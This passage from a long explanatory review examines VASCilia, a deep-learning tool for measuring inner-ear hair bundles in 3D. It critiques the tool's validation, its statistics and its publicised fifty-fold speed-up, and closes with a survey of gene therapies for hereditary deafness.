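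For all three trials, the researchers reported only screenshots, without counting missed bundles or false masks or comparing the results with hand-drawn outlines. The screenshots can show that the program didn't fail completely, but not whether it missed 2% of the bundles or 15%, and readers don't know how the researchers picked them. The closest the group came to a measurement outside its usual images was a comparison of bundle angles in *Pcdh15* mutant mice, where VASCilia's average was close to the manual one. If the group had outlined even five of Lab A's stacks by hand, it could have reported F1 and IoU scores for them, as it did for its own tissue.

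### Known limits and fine-tuning

Kassim and colleagues point out that every measurement in VASCilia depends on the masks. They expect the masks to be worse on images that differ a lot from the training data, such as images of vestibular hair cells. These cells, in the balance organs of the inner ear, also carry bundles, but the training stacks included none of them. Other stains, other microscopes and very noisy images can also make the masks worse.

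The researchers also warn about heavy processing before the analysis, such as denoising or deconvolution, which reverses some of the microscope's blur by computer. However, they present the human images as a success even though those images had gone through deconvolution. The warning is therefore best read as a reason to check the masks on such images rather than exclude the images.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the mask network on a small set of outlined images from the new source. Correcting VASCilia's own masks instead of drawing new ones saves a lot of work, since a full stack can contain up to 60 bundles and about 1,000 separate outlines. The program then cleans up the corrected masks by clearing any pixels that two masks share and keeping only the largest piece when separate pieces carry the same number. It also checks that every image has a matching mask and that the user has supplied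 both training and validation images. After training, the user selects the new network by changing a path in the settings file.

The group doesn't say how many stacks this takes. A laboratory could find out by setting aside a few outlined stacks for testing and adding training stacks until the test score stops improving. The test would also provide the missing score for the laboratory's own images.

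The built-in training covers only the mask network. If the Z-Focus Tracker or PCPAlignNet fails on unusual images, users can trim and rotate them by hand, but retraining those networks requires programming. Fine-tuning can also make results harder to compare. If two laboratories outline bundles differently in their training data, for example if one draws slightly further down towards the cuticular plate, their bundle heights may differ even for identical tissue.

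VASCilia outlines whole bundles, so it can't count the stereocilia in a bundle or measure each row, as Krey and colleagues did with extensive manual correction. Kassim and colleagues leave a model that could do this to future work, and think it would need much sharper images and new training data in which people have marked every stereocilium. For sharper images, they suggest STED, a microscope technique that narrows the glowing spot to pick out finer detail, or expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue before imaging it.

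### What a user needs

The paper describes VASCilia as easy to install. That is true by the standards of research software, but a biologist who has never used a command line may need help. UCSD Manor Lab lists these requirements:

- Windows 10 or 11, with Ubuntu 20.04 (a version of Linux) running inside it through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL)
- an NVIDIA graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, of about the level of a GeForce RTX 4070 Ti or better
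- preferably 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory

The Linux part is needed for Detectron2, the software library that the mask network uses. The guide gives no instructions for Apple computers. After setting up Linux, the user downloads the trained networks and a sample stack, installs the plugin with a few typed commands, and edits a settings file so that the program can find the files it needs. The guide suggests asking an IT department for help if some Windows features need to be switched on.

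Some settings matter particularly for images from another microscope. The program can enlarge images less than about 900 pixels across and shrink those over about 2,500, which would include the 2,664 × 2,664 pixel human images described in the 2024 preprint. If an image is small but its bundles are already a suitable size, the program can add a border instead. It asks for the physical pixel size if the image file doesn't give it, and users can also choose to enter it themselves. A wrong value would distort every height in the stack, even if the masks were perfect.

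## What the tool found in mutant mice

Kassim's group used VASCilia to study two kinds of deaf mouse, one lacking the protein EPS8 and the other lacking working cadherin-23. Biologists already knew what both mutations do to a hair bundle, so most of the results test whether an automatic analysis can detect a known defect. A few go beyond known defects, especially a claim about how much actin a bundle contains.

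### What the two proteins do

EPS8 sits at the tips of the stereocilia, where their actin filaments grow. The motor protein myosin XVa carries it there together with the protein whirlin, according to *Alternative Splice Forms Influence Functions of Whirlin in Mechanosensory Hair Cell Stereocilia*. In *Eps8 Regulates Hair Bundle Length and Functional Maturation*, Zampini, Rüttiger and colleagues (2011) found that mice without EPS8 were profoundly deaf. The tallest stereocilia on their inner hair cells were 1.4 µm high instead of 4.1 µm, and the bundles had extra rows of short stereocilia. The tip links were present, and bending a bundle still produced an electrical current.

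It is less clear how EPS8 makes stereocilia longer. In early biochemical tests it seemed to cap actin filaments, which should stop them growing, yet protrusions without it are too short. A preprint, *EPS8 dampens the growth dynamics and prolongs the lifetime of actin-based protrusions*, may reconcile these results. In filopodia, another kind of thin, actin-filled protrusion, extra EPS8 slowed growth but made the protrusions last longer. When the researchers suddenly disabled EPS8, the filopodia quickly disappeared. They propose that EPS8 is a "leaky" cap that slows growth but prevents collapse. Stereocilia last much longer than filopodia, so the balance between these two effects may differ in stereocilia.

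Cadherin-23 forms the upper part of the tip link, and protocadherin-15 forms the lower part. Krey and colleagues explain that in young bundles, the two proteins also form temporary links between the shafts of stereocilia. These links may help neighbouring stereocilia in the same row grow to the same length, which doesn't happen in mice without cadherin-23.

### Bundle heights without EPS8

For the main *Eps8* study, the researchers analyzed 18 stacks from 5-day-old mice, three normal and three knockout. Each mouse supplied one stack from the base, one from the middle and one from the apex. Bundles at this age are short and hard to measure by hand.

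In both groups, the bundles became taller from base to apex, and the knockouts' bundles were significantly shorter than normal. The difference in height was statistically significant at each step along the cochlea except from base to middle in the knockouts' inner hair cells.

Kassim and colleagues also measured the height of the bundles on inner hair cells from the middle of the cochlea in 30-day-old mice. The 14 normal bundles averaged 3.59 µm and the 15 knockout bundles 1.22 µm. The shortest normal bundle (3.12 µm) was about twice as tall as the tallest knockout bundle (1.53 µm).

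The knockout average is 34% of the normal average. Zampini and colleagues found the same proportion with electron microscopy, although both of their averages are about 15% higher. Some difference was likely because they measured cells near the apex, where bundles are taller. They also measured only nine normal and eight knockout stereocilia in the tallest row, so the exact match in proportion is partly luck. Still, agreement between two laboratories using different microscopes and methods is better evidence of accuracy than a low p-value.

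### Adding up the brightness

To measure a stain or protein, VASCilia lays each bundle's mask over the image and adds up the brightness of the voxels inside. It can also calculate their average brightness and subtract the background. The total depends on how many slices the mask covers, which can vary with the strength of the stain as well as with the bundle itself. The program therefore offers three ways to add up the slices:

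- Mode 1 adds every slice in the bundle's mask.
- Mode 2 adds only the top *n* slices of each bundle, where *n* is the number of slices in the shallowest bundle.
- Mode 3 extends every bundle to the depth of the deepest one, by repeating the value of its own weakest slice.

The choice can change which of two bundles appears to contain more stain, as in this invented example:

| Bundle | Signal in each slice | Mode 1 | Mode 2 (*n* = 4) | Mode 3 (7 slices) |
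|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30, 40, 40, 10 | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| Tall | 20, 30, 30, 30, 20, 20, 10 | 160 | 110 | 160 |

In the 30-day-old mice, the researchers measured an antibody against EPS8. They divided each bundle's total by the highest total in either group, which gave averages of 0.616 for normal bundles and 0.094 for knockouts. They label the spreads, 0.059 and 0.012, as standard deviations, but their t of 8.63 fits only if these are standard errors (the uncertainty of each average):

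(0.616 − 0.094) / √(0.059² + 0.012²) = 8.7

Standard deviations of that size would give a t of about 32. The actual standard deviations must be about 0.22 and 0.05, so individual bundles varied almost four times as much as the paper suggests. The difference between the groups is still very large.

The knockouts cannot make EPS8, so their remaining 15% of the signal is presumably background. Some of the drop comes from size, because a shorter bundle has fewer voxels to add up. If the signal were only an even background glow and the bundles differed only in height, the knockout total would be about 34% of normal. It was 15%, so the missing protein probably explains the rest of the drop. Comparing average brightness per voxel would largely remove the effect of size.

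### Does a taller bundle contain more actin?

In the 5-day-old mice, the phalloidin signal fell from base to apex in both genotypes and both types of hair cell, the opposite of the trend in height. The highest median was 0.84, in normal inner hair cells at the base, and the lowest was 0.11, in the knockouts' outer hair cells at the apex. The researchers scaled the values from 0 for the dimmest bundle in the study to 1 for the brightest, so the roughly eightfold difference between these medians does not mean an eightfold difference in actin.

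Kassim and colleagues conclude that actin content "does not necessarily increase with bundle height". They suggest that actin is more densely packed in the shorter bundles at the base.

The researchers used mode 2, which does not measure a bundle's whole content. In the example above, the tall bundle contains a third more signal than the short one but scores lower in mode 2, which leaves out the last three slices. For upright bundles, this mode leaves out much of the signal that extra height would add. The researchers note that when depth is equal, the total depends mainly on the bundle's width and actin density. Their result is therefore better evidence of how bright the upper part of a bundle is than of how much actin the whole bundle contains.

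They also set *n* separately for each stack. Suppose every bundle in two stacks gives 20 units of signal per slice, but the shallowest bundle covers eight slices in one stack and five in the other. Each bundle's total would be 160 in the first stack and 100 in the second, although all the bundles were equally bright. Basal and apical bundles always come from different stacks, so a difference in *n* could create a gradient or hide one. A single mask that was too shallow would lower the total for every deeper bundle in its stack. Uneven staining between pieces of tissue could have a similar effect. Repeating the analysis with mode 1, and with one value of *n* for all 18 stacks, would show how much the gradient depends on these choices.

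The gradient might be a real effect of development. Hair cells in mice mature from the base towards the apex during the first week after birth, according to *Developmental Gene Expression Profiling along the Tonotopic Axis of the Mouse Cochlea*. Stereocilia on inner hair cells near the apex are still widening during the first eight days, according to *Myosin-dependent short actin filaments contribute to peripheral widening in developing stereocilia*. At five days, basal stereocilia may be thicker because they are further along in this process. If so, the gradient could weaken or disappear in older mice. Kassim and colleagues warn in the caption to their results that it may not apply to other ages.

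The general idea that actin content and height can vary independently is much older than VASCilia. In *The actin filament content of hair cells of the bird cochlea*, Tilney and Tilney (1988) calculated that the total amount of actin was nearly constant from cell to cell, although the length, width and number of stereocilia varied. Similarly, Krey and colleagues found that the tallest stereocilia in mice grew thicker and gained volume in the first eight days after birth without getting longer.

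One of their results fits less easily with the *Eps8* study. At seven and a half days, they found no significant difference in total stereocilia volume between control mice and mice without working myosin XVa, the motor protein that carries EPS8 to the tips. Those mutants' bundles are also very short, but they have extra rows of stereocilia. In the *Eps8* knockouts, the phalloidin signal was significantly lower than normal. This could be because the gene or age was different, or because one study measured the volume of whole bundles and the other added up brightness over a limited depth.

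### Measuring disorder in *Cdh23* mutants

A disorganized bundle can have a normal average height, so the researchers used texture analysis to compare bundles from *Cdh23* mutants with normal-looking bundles from littermates that had one working copy of the gene. VASCilia cropped a small image around each bundle, producing 176 images from the mutants and 187 from the littermates.

One set of texture measures comes from a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side. These two small grids contain the same nine pixel values in different arrangements:

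| Tidy grid | Jumbled grid |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 2 0 3 |
| 2 2 2 | 0 3 2 |
| 3 3 3 | 3 0 2 |

Reading from left to right, each grid has six pairs of neighbours. In the tidy grid, the pairs are 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3, each occurring twice. The jumbled grid contains 0–3 twice and four other pairs once each. Four measures summarise the pairs:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Tidy | Jumbled |
|---|---|---|---|
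| Contrast | Average squared difference within a pair | 0 | 6 |
| Homogeneity | Average of 1 / (1 + squared difference) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Energy | Sum of the squared share of each kind of pair | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Correlation | How closely the second value follows the first | 1 | −0.71 |

Some programs take the square root of the energy, and most can also compare pixels in other directions or further apart.

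The researchers also used local binary patterns, which compare each pixel with the eight around it. A neighbour scores 1 if it is at least as bright as the central pixel and 0 if it is darker. Read clockwise from the top left, the scores in the tidy grid form the code 00011111, with all the ones in a single block, as expected at an edge. The jumbled grid gives 00100010, in which the ones are scattered. The program sorts these codes into numbered bins and counts how many pixels in the crop fall into each. In a common version with ten bins, bins 0 to 8 hold the orderly patterns, sorted by their number of ones, and bin 9 holds the irregular patterns.

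All four co-occurrence measures differed in the expected direction:

| Measure (median) | Controls | *Cdh23* mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 74.76 | 136.88 |
| Homogeneity | 0.1782 | 0.1368 |
| Energy | 0.0157 | 0.0147 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Kassim and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for every measure, but the differences range from large to tiny. Contrast was 83% higher in the mutants, and energy was 6% lower. Seven of the binary-pattern bins also differed between the groups.

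Contrast is also sensitive to brightness. If every pixel value doubles, the differences between neighbours double too, and contrast rises fourfold. Images that were 35% brighter would therefore produce the whole 83% increase without any change in the bundles. The researchers do not mention evening out brightness between stacks in their account of the texture analysis. Correlation would not change with such scaling, but it was one of the measures that barely differed. The mutant bundles were visibly disorganized, so the texture measures probably did detect some of that disorder, but it is unclear how much of the difference came from it.

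### The classifier and its 73 test crops

The researchers then tested whether a program could use the texture measures to tell the two groups apart. They used a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the contrast is above 100, and its result counts as a vote for one group. The trees are trained on different random samples of the data, so they don't all make the same mistakes.

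The forest trained on 290 crops and correctly classified 69 of the 73 held-out crops (94.5%). Always guessing the larger group would be correct about 52% of the time. If the crops were independent, the true accuracy on similar crops would probably be between about 87% and 98%.

However, crops from the same animal were probably in both the training and test sets. The researchers describe the test data as held-out crops, not held-out animals or stacks. The numbers also match a random split of individual crops, since 20% of 363 is 72.6, which rounds up to 73. In such a split, the chance that 20 crops from one stack would all be in the training set is only about 1% (0.8²⁰).

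This matters because all the crops from one stack share a genotype, staining, brightness and noise. The forest could learn to recognise a stack by its staining, brightness and noise, and so give the right genotype without detecting any disorder. The group avoided this problem when training its mask network by keeping each stack entirely in either the training set or the test set. For the texture study, it could train the forest on all the animals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each animal. Until then, the 94.5% shows that the measures separate these sets of images, but not how well they would classify a new mouse.

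### The cadherin-23 signal

In 7-day-old mice, the group also measured an antibody against cadherin-23 in bundles from the middle of the cochlea. It used seven mutant and six control datasets:

| Cells | Controls | Mutants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner hair cells | 0.621 (24 bundles) | 0.352 (34 bundles) | 0.269 |
| Outer hair cells | 0.417 (52 bundles) | 0.137 (78 bundles) | 0.280 |

As in the phalloidin study, the scale runs from the dimmest bundle at 0 to the brightest at 1.

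Inner hair cells had a higher signal than outer hair cells in both control and mutant mice, but the difference between controls and mutants was almost the same in both cell types. If the signal in the mutants is mostly background, then background accounts for most of the inner cells' higher values, and the two cell types contain similar amounts of cadherin-23. Inner hair cells could collect more background because their bundles have a larger volume. The mutants may also retain some faulty protein that the antibody still binds to, which would make this estimate less reliable.

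The researchers say the drop is consistent with cadherin-23 being needed to keep stereocilia organized. But the antibody result shows only that mutant bundles contain less of the protein, as expected. The evidence that its loss causes disorder comes from the shape of the bundles.

### Bundles or animals?

The texture tests count each crop as a separate observation, and the test on 30-day-old mice does the same with each bundle. But bundles from the same mouse are not independent, so adding more bundles cannot make up for having few mice, as with the height measurements.

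A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of bundles in a group, m is the number from each animal, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between animals. If a group contains 180 bundles, 60 from each of three animals, and ρ is only 0.1, the effective number of bundles is 180 / (1 + 59 × 0.1), or about 26. The true standard error is then 2.6 times the one calculated by treating the bundles as independent. A t of 5, which would have a p-value of about one in a million if the bundles were independent, shrinks to 1.9. With six animals in the whole comparison, its p-value would be about 0.13.

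Krey and colleagues dealt with this problem when they measured stereocilia in tip-link mutants. They averaged the values within each cell, grouped five or six cells by cochlea, and used a nested test to compare the four cochleae in each group. Kassim's group could have done the same with a few more animals. Their 5-day *Eps8* study had three animals per group, which is too few for some tests. The Mann–Whitney test, which they used for texture, cannot give a p-value below 0.1 when it compares three animals with three others.

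This makes the published p-values unreliable as a measure of certainty. There is still no reasonable doubt that the *Eps8* knockouts have short bundles, because the groups did not overlap at 30 days and other laboratories had found the same defect. But the phalloidin gradient and the small differences in energy and correlation need a statistical test that treats each animal as one data point.

### From "novel biological findings" to case studies

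The group became more cautious about these results before publication. In the September 2025 version of *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)*, the abstract called the work on both mutants "novel biological findings" and said the *Eps8* study revealed that total actin content need not scale with bundle height. In the January 2026 paper, the researchers called the two studies "case studies" and removed the actin claim from the abstract. They kept the claim in the discussion but limited it to actin measured with phalloidin in 5-day-old mice.

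The later version also added the warning about other ages and the two antibody experiments. The experiments made the paper a stronger description of the tool because they tested whether VASCilia could detect the loss of a protein each mutant was known to lack. Reviewers or editors may have asked for the changes, but neither version gives a reason.

VASCilia found short bundles in *Eps8* knockouts, disorganized bundles in *Cdh23* mutants and taller bundles towards the apex. All three patterns were already established, so these results are better described as case studies than as discoveries, though they count in the tool's favour. The texture scores are a new way to quantify a known defect.

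The phalloidin gradient in young mice is the result most likely to be a new biological finding. The group already has ten stacks from 21-day-old mice. If these cover all three regions, the group could use them for a first check of whether the gradient lasts beyond the first week.

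## Publication, the fifty-fold claim and the NSF feature, 2026

PLOS Biology published the paper by Kassim and colleagues on 20 January 2026, 19 months after the group posted its first preprint. UC San Diego announced the tool later that month. The hearing trade press then covered it, including HHTM in *New AI Tool Enhances 3D Visualization of Cochlear Hair Cells* (2026) on 27 January. The website Biomedical Picture of the Day featured the tool on 7 February in *Seeing Sound Sensors*, where Goff (2026) described it as a plug-in for analysing microscope data that lets researchers measure bundles quickly.

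The National Science Foundation (NSF) followed with an episode of its podcast, Discovery Files. Play Podcasts' *NSF's Discovery Files Podcast* lists the 13-minute episode, "VASCilia", under 1 June. The series mainly presents work that NSF supports, so an episode is publicity for the agency's grants, not an independent review of the research.

By 3 June NSF had also posted a notice about the episode on its website, with the same two-sentence description as its podcast page, *VASCilia*. In the first sentence, NSF says that advances in AI generally could substantially affect the lives of Americans with hearing loss. In the second, it introduces Kassim as a postdoctoral fellow in a group "supported in part by NSF" and credits her tool with "unparalleled insights" into hair cells. A reader could easily take the first sentence as a claim about VASCilia, especially under the headline *AI-driven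 tool targets hearing loss*. The software could benefit patients only through the research that uses it.

### Who paid for the work

UC San Diego identifies the NSF money as award 2014862 from the NeuroNex (Next Generation Networks for Neuroscience) program. The award almost certainly belongs to a project announced in UT Austin's *International Project to Delve Into the Mysteries of Brain Connections* (2020). The neuroscientist Kristen Harris leads that project, which studies what strengthens or weakens synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Uri Manor, then at the Salk Institute, was a named collaborator. NSF gave the American part of the team $17.5 million over five years for work at 11 institutions.

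UT Austin does not give the award number, but the publications that NSF lists under 2014862 closely match the project. Most are about synapses or maps of the brain's wiring. The list also includes general microscopy software, such as PSSR2, which uses deep learning to sharpen and clean up images and has a napari plugin. VASCilia has more in common with these programs than with the synapse studies. The $17.5 million paid mainly for other research, and UC San Diego does not break down VASCilia's funding by source, so the award does not show what the tool cost.

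The other funders were the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (through an award for imaging scientists), the Grohne and Mathers family foundations, and the National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (through two grants). The Salk Institute's microscopy centre supported the imaging, with money from the Waitt Foundation, the National Cancer Institute and the San Diego Nathan Shock Center.

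### How the group arrived at fifty

The best-known number in the publicity is that VASCilia makes the work 50 times faster. It comes from a comparison of two ways to measure bundle heights in ten stacks of 50 bundles each. By hand in Fiji, at 5.5 minutes per bundle, the work takes

10 × 50 × 5.5 = 2,750 minutes, or about 46 hours.

When the user presses a button, VASCilia calculates every height in a stack in one second. Kassim and colleagues then allow up to five minutes per stack to correct the points at the tip and base of the bundles. Ten stacks therefore take about 50 minutes, a 55-fold speedup over 2,750 minutes. UC San Diego rounded the speedup down to 50-fold.

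Nearly all of the 50 minutes is human work. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how many bundles the user has to correct, much more than on how fast the program runs. The 2024 version of *VASCilia (Vision Analysis StereoCilia)* has the same totals but says that the five minutes cover fewer than ten bundles per stack. The 2026 paper leaves out that limit. If ten corrections take five minutes, each takes about 30 seconds, and the speed-up for other numbers of corrections follows:

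| Bundles corrected, out of 50 per stack | Time for ten stacks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 seconds | 16,500 times |
| 5 | 25 minutes | 110 times |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 55 times |
| 25 | 125 minutes | 22 times |
| 50 | 250 minutes | 11 times |

The fifty-fold figure therefore assumes that about four in five bundles need no correction, which may be reasonable for well-ordered tissue. The group made its manual corrections on bundles without a typical V shape, which are common near the apex and in some mutants, so the tool probably saves less time on the samples that are hardest to measure by hand. Even if every bundle needed correcting, the work would go 11 times faster.

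Users also have to check which bundles need correcting, and it is unclear from either version whether the five minutes include this. If they don't, checking each of 50 bundles for five seconds would add about four minutes per stack and reduce the speed-up to about 30. The speed-up would also be lower for smaller stacks if correction still took five minutes. For 42 bundles, about the average in the group's hand-outlined stacks, it would be 46.

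The estimate for manual work is also uncertain. Kassim and colleagues report an average of 5.5 minutes per bundle, but not how many bundles they timed or how much the times varied. A practised person who needed only two minutes per bundle would finish the 500 bundles in about 17 hours, and VASCilia would be 20 times faster.

These adjustments don't change the practical conclusion much. Few laboratories would spend 46 hours measuring 500 bundles by hand. They usually measure a sample, so many users will probably gain more measurements rather than free time. The group's main *Eps8* study, for example, used 18 stacks. At 42 bundles per stack, measuring every height by hand would take about 69 hours, while corrections in VASCilia would take an hour and a half.

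### Analysis time and imaging time

UC San Diego wrote that the tool "accelerates the imaging process by 50-fold". The rest of the sentence explains that the slow step was interpreting the images by hand, but the quoted phrase suggests that researchers can take the images faster. Hearing Review's *AI Tool Automates 3D Analysis of Cochlear Stereocilia* repeated the claim about the imaging process, although its summary line referred more accurately to "imaging analysis".

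VASCilia does not speed up the microscope. Kassim's group set its laser to spend 2.3 microseconds on each pixel, so a slice of 1,500 × 1,500 pixels would take at least 5.2 seconds to scan. A stack of 48 slices, about the average in the group's test of the Z-Focus Tracker, would take about four minutes. Ten such stacks would take about 41 minutes to scan, compared with the 50 minutes allowed for measuring them. This excludes the time spent finding the right piece of tissue and focusing.

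Preparing the tissue takes even longer. After overnight fixation and dissection, staining took the group another 90 minutes. Suppose dissection, staining and microscopy for ten stacks take 20 hours of a researcher's time. Measuring the stacks manually would bring the total to about 66 hours, while using VASCilia would bring it to about 21, making the whole experiment roughly three times faster. VASCilia also removes the most tedious part of the work.

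The 50 minutes also exclude loading, trimming and rotating the stack and outlining the bundles. Version 1.1.0 automated the trimming and rotation, which saves users time, but the published fifty-fold figure stayed the same because it never counted those steps. The computer still needs time to process each stack, but with batch processing nobody has to wait at the desk.

Kassim's group did the extensive work of outlining bundles for the training data, so a laboratory that uses the finished network doesn't have to repeat it. A laboratory that has to fine-tune the network for its own images still needs to outline some bundles, though fewer. If it has only a few stacks to measure, this could use up much of the time the network saves.

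Kassim's statement was narrower than the university's. She told UC San Diego that the group had cut the time needed "to analyze the length of these cells" by a factor of 50. This matches the experiment, except that the experiment measured the length of the bundles rather than the cells. She added that users could get many other 2D and 3D measurements in minutes instead of "years of manual analysis".

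The fifty-fold figure is a poor guide to those other measurements. A person can measure a bundle's height with two marks, but to measure its volume or the stain inside it, they have to outline the bundle in every slice. According to the 2024 preprint, separating the stereocilia from the rest of the tissue by hand can take many hours per stack. If it takes ten hours and checking VASCilia's masks takes only a few minutes, the saving for volume is well over fifty-fold.

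"Years" is still an exaggeration for most projects. At ten hours per stack, one person working 1,800 hours a year could outline 180 stacks, four times as many as the 45 that the group used to develop and test its first network. The paper makes a more modest claim, that VASCilia reduces months of work to hours across thousands of bundles. The group's timings support this. Measuring the heights of 3,000 bundles by hand would take 275 hours, or about seven working weeks, while correcting them in VASCilia would take about five hours.

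### New views of existing images

UC San Diego also said that the tool provides "previously unseen 3D views" of hair cells. The images from an ordinary confocal microscope are already three-dimensional before VASCilia opens them, and the program does not sharpen them or reveal structures that the microscope missed. Researchers could already rotate such images on screen, and Kassim and colleagues credit two commercial programs, Imaris and Arivis, with advanced 3D visualization.

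VASCilia's contribution is to separate the bundles from one another. Once the program has made its masks, a user can hide the other glowing actin around the bundles, give each bundle its own colour, or view a single bundle from the side. A patient person could produce the same view by hand, so "previously impractical" would be a fairer description than "previously unseen".

Kassim and colleagues object to commercial software mainly because it is expensive, because users often cannot see how its models work or what data trained them, and because its developers did not design it for crowded bundles in phalloidin-stained tissue. The first two objections are strong reasons for a laboratory to prefer open-source software. The third is plausible, and it fits the experience of Krey and colleagues, who had to correct many of Imaris's surfaces by hand. But Kassim's group did not run Imaris or Arivis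 on its own test stacks, so readers cannot tell from the paper how large VASCilia's advantage is.

The phrase "unparalleled insights" appears in both the university's announcement and NSF's description. It has some basis as a claim about scale, since no earlier hair cell tool could measure the 3D shape of every bundle in a stack with so little manual work. But it is wrong about detail, because Krey and colleagues measured individual stereocilia, which VASCilia cannot separate, and electron microscopes show their surfaces far more sharply. "Insights" also implies discoveries, while the *Eps8* and *Cdh23* studies mostly recovered defects that biologists already knew about.

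Kassim told UC San Diego more specifically that the tool can detect and measure "subtle patterns of cellular disorganization" that people find hard to measure. Kassim is right about the difficulty, since nobody would calculate texture scores for hundreds of bundles by hand. But the group tested those scores on *Cdh23* mutants, whose bundles the paper describes as visibly disorganized. A test of subtle disorder would need bundles that look normal or nearly normal to an experienced biologist, for example from mice in the first days after a moderate noise exposure. It would also need a later hearing test or electron microscope image to show which bundles were damaged.

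## Uses in hearing-loss research and other tools, 2025 to 2026

VASCilia could help researchers develop treatments for hearing loss by showing whether an experimental therapy has repaired the hair bundles of treated animals. This would be most useful for genes whose mutations stunt or disorganize the bundle, because a change in its shape is then direct evidence of repair. It would be less useful for the gene therapy that now lets some deaf children hear, which corrects a fault elsewhere in the cell and should not change how the bundles look.

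### Repairing bundles in mice without EPS8

Manor was working on a treatment for stunted bundles before VASCilia existed. In *AAV-mediated rescue of Eps8 expression in vivo restores hair-cell function* (2022), Jing-Yi Jeng, Manor and colleagues treated *Eps8* knockout mice with a working copy of the gene. They delivered it in an adeno-associated virus (AAV), a type of virus researchers use to carry genes into cells. They injected a microlitre of the virus through the round window, a thin membrane at the base of the cochlea, one or two days after the mice were born.

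Near the apex, the virus reached about 94% of the inner hair cells but only 44% of the outer ones. About three weeks later, roughly 20% of the apical hair cells had fully recovered. Others had a mixture of long and short stereocilia, and some had hardly changed.

The repaired inner hair cells also worked. In untreated knockouts, pushing a bundle produced a current almost twice the normal size (1,807 picoamperes compared with 944), probably because the extra rows of stereocilia carry extra ion channels. In repaired cells the current was 1,259 picoamperes, not significantly different from normal. These cells also developed adult ion channels and released their chemical messenger normally.

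The mice still could not hear. Electrodes on the head detected no recovery in the response to sound, and a microphone in the ear canal detected no return of the faint sounds that healthy outer hair cells produce. Too few cells had recovered, and the outer hair cells had a further problem. Their tallest stereocilia normally attach to the tectorial membrane above them and leave imprints in it. Even where outer bundles had grown to nearly normal height, their tips lacked stereocilin, a protein involved in this attachment, and the membrane had no imprints.

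The timing of the injections also mattered. Mice injected three days after birth or as adults showed almost no recovery. Cells at the base of the cochlea, which develop two or three days ahead of those at the apex, did not recover even after the earliest injections. The researchers suggest that treatment in people may have to begin in the womb. Mice cannot hear until about 12 days after birth, whereas a human baby's cochlea already works at birth, so the period in which treatment could work in people would presumably end well before birth.

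### What measuring every bundle would add

The researchers measured heights by hand, and only in inner hair cells. They chose treated cells that had EPS8 at the tips of their stereocilia, and found no significant difference from normal height (p = 0.89). This is good evidence that a bundle can grow properly once EPS8 reaches the tips. It does not show how much of the cochlea the treatment repaired, because the researchers left out treated cells in which EPS8 never reached the tips.

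An average over all the bundles would not show that either. If 20% of the bundles measure 4.1 µm after treatment, 40% measure 2.5 µm and 40% measure 1.4 µm, the average is about 2.4 µm. It would be the same if the treatment had brought every bundle to 2.4 µm and fully repaired none. Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by measuring the height of each bundle, and could also see which rows and regions had recovered.

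A small sample also gives a poor estimate of the share of bundles repaired. If 20% have recovered, a researcher who measures ten at random has about an 11% chance of finding none. Finding two in ten is consistent with a true share of about 6% to 51%, while finding 40 in 200 narrows the range to about 15% to 26%. These ranges apply to a single cochlea, and an injection can work better in some animals than in others.

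VASCilia can also add up the EPS8 signal in each bundle, so researchers could check whether taller bundles contain more of the protein. But the total would not show where in the bundle the protein is. In the treated adults, and in treated cells at the base, EPS8 was spread along the stereocilia instead of gathering at the tips, and most of the stereocilia stayed short. A bundle like this could still have a high total, so researchers would also have to look at the images or write an extra step that measures the signal near the tip.

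VASCilia also would not have detected the missing attachment to the tectorial membrane, because phalloidin does not stain stereocilin. The researchers found that fault by using an antibody and by peeling off the membrane to look for imprints. Bundle height is a useful early test for a treatment like this one, but a hearing test has to follow.

### The gene therapy that works in people

Manor told UC San Diego that children born deaf can now hear because of gene therapy, almost certainly referring to treatment for faults in the *OTOF* gene. This gene carries the instructions for otoferlin, a protein that inner hair cells need to release their chemical messenger onto the auditory nerve. Without otoferlin, the hair bundle still bends and the cell responds, but the signal does not reach the nerve properly.

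The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such treatment, Regeneron's Otarmeni, in April 2026. A surgeon infuses it into the cochlea once. The gene is too long for one AAV, so the treatment splits it between two, and the parts join inside the cell. According to the FDA's *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (2026), patients must have working outer hair cells and no cochlear implant in the treated ear.

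The approval rests on one continuing trial in 24 children aged 10 months to 16 years. All had profound hearing loss, meaning that the quietest sound they could detect (their hearing threshold) was above 90 decibels. Of the 20 children with results at 24 weeks, 16 had an average threshold of 70 decibels or lower, and 14 showed a measurable nerve response to clicks. With so few children, the true success rate on the 70-decibel measure could be from about 56% to 94%. The trial had no untreated group, but this is a smaller weakness than usual because records of more than 200 people with the condition show no improvement without treatment.

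Other published percentages come from different groups of patients or different follow-up times. *Sound effects*, a commentary on the first 12 children, reports that nine gained enough hearing to no longer need a cochlear implant and three had normal hearing within six months. The 75% success rate in some accounts comes from those nine children. UW Otolaryngology's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* gives 42% with normal hearing after longer follow-up, which would match five of the 12 children.

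A larger trial at eight centres tested another AAV treatment for the same gene in 42 people aged from under 1 to 32. According to *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction*, the investigators classified 38 of them (90%) as having recovered hearing, with follow-up of up to two and a half years. Because the trials defined success differently, the 90% doesn't show that this treatment works better than Otarmeni.

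It is still uncertain how long the benefit lasts and whether patients could receive a second dose if it fades. *Restoration, Not Bypass* discusses both questions. Because the FDA granted accelerated approval, Regeneron must still confirm the benefit by following patients for two years and measuring their hearing, speech and quality of life. It has also agreed to study long-term safety, including a theoretical risk of cancer. In the first 24 patients, side effects such as ear infections, nausea and dizziness were mostly mild or moderate.

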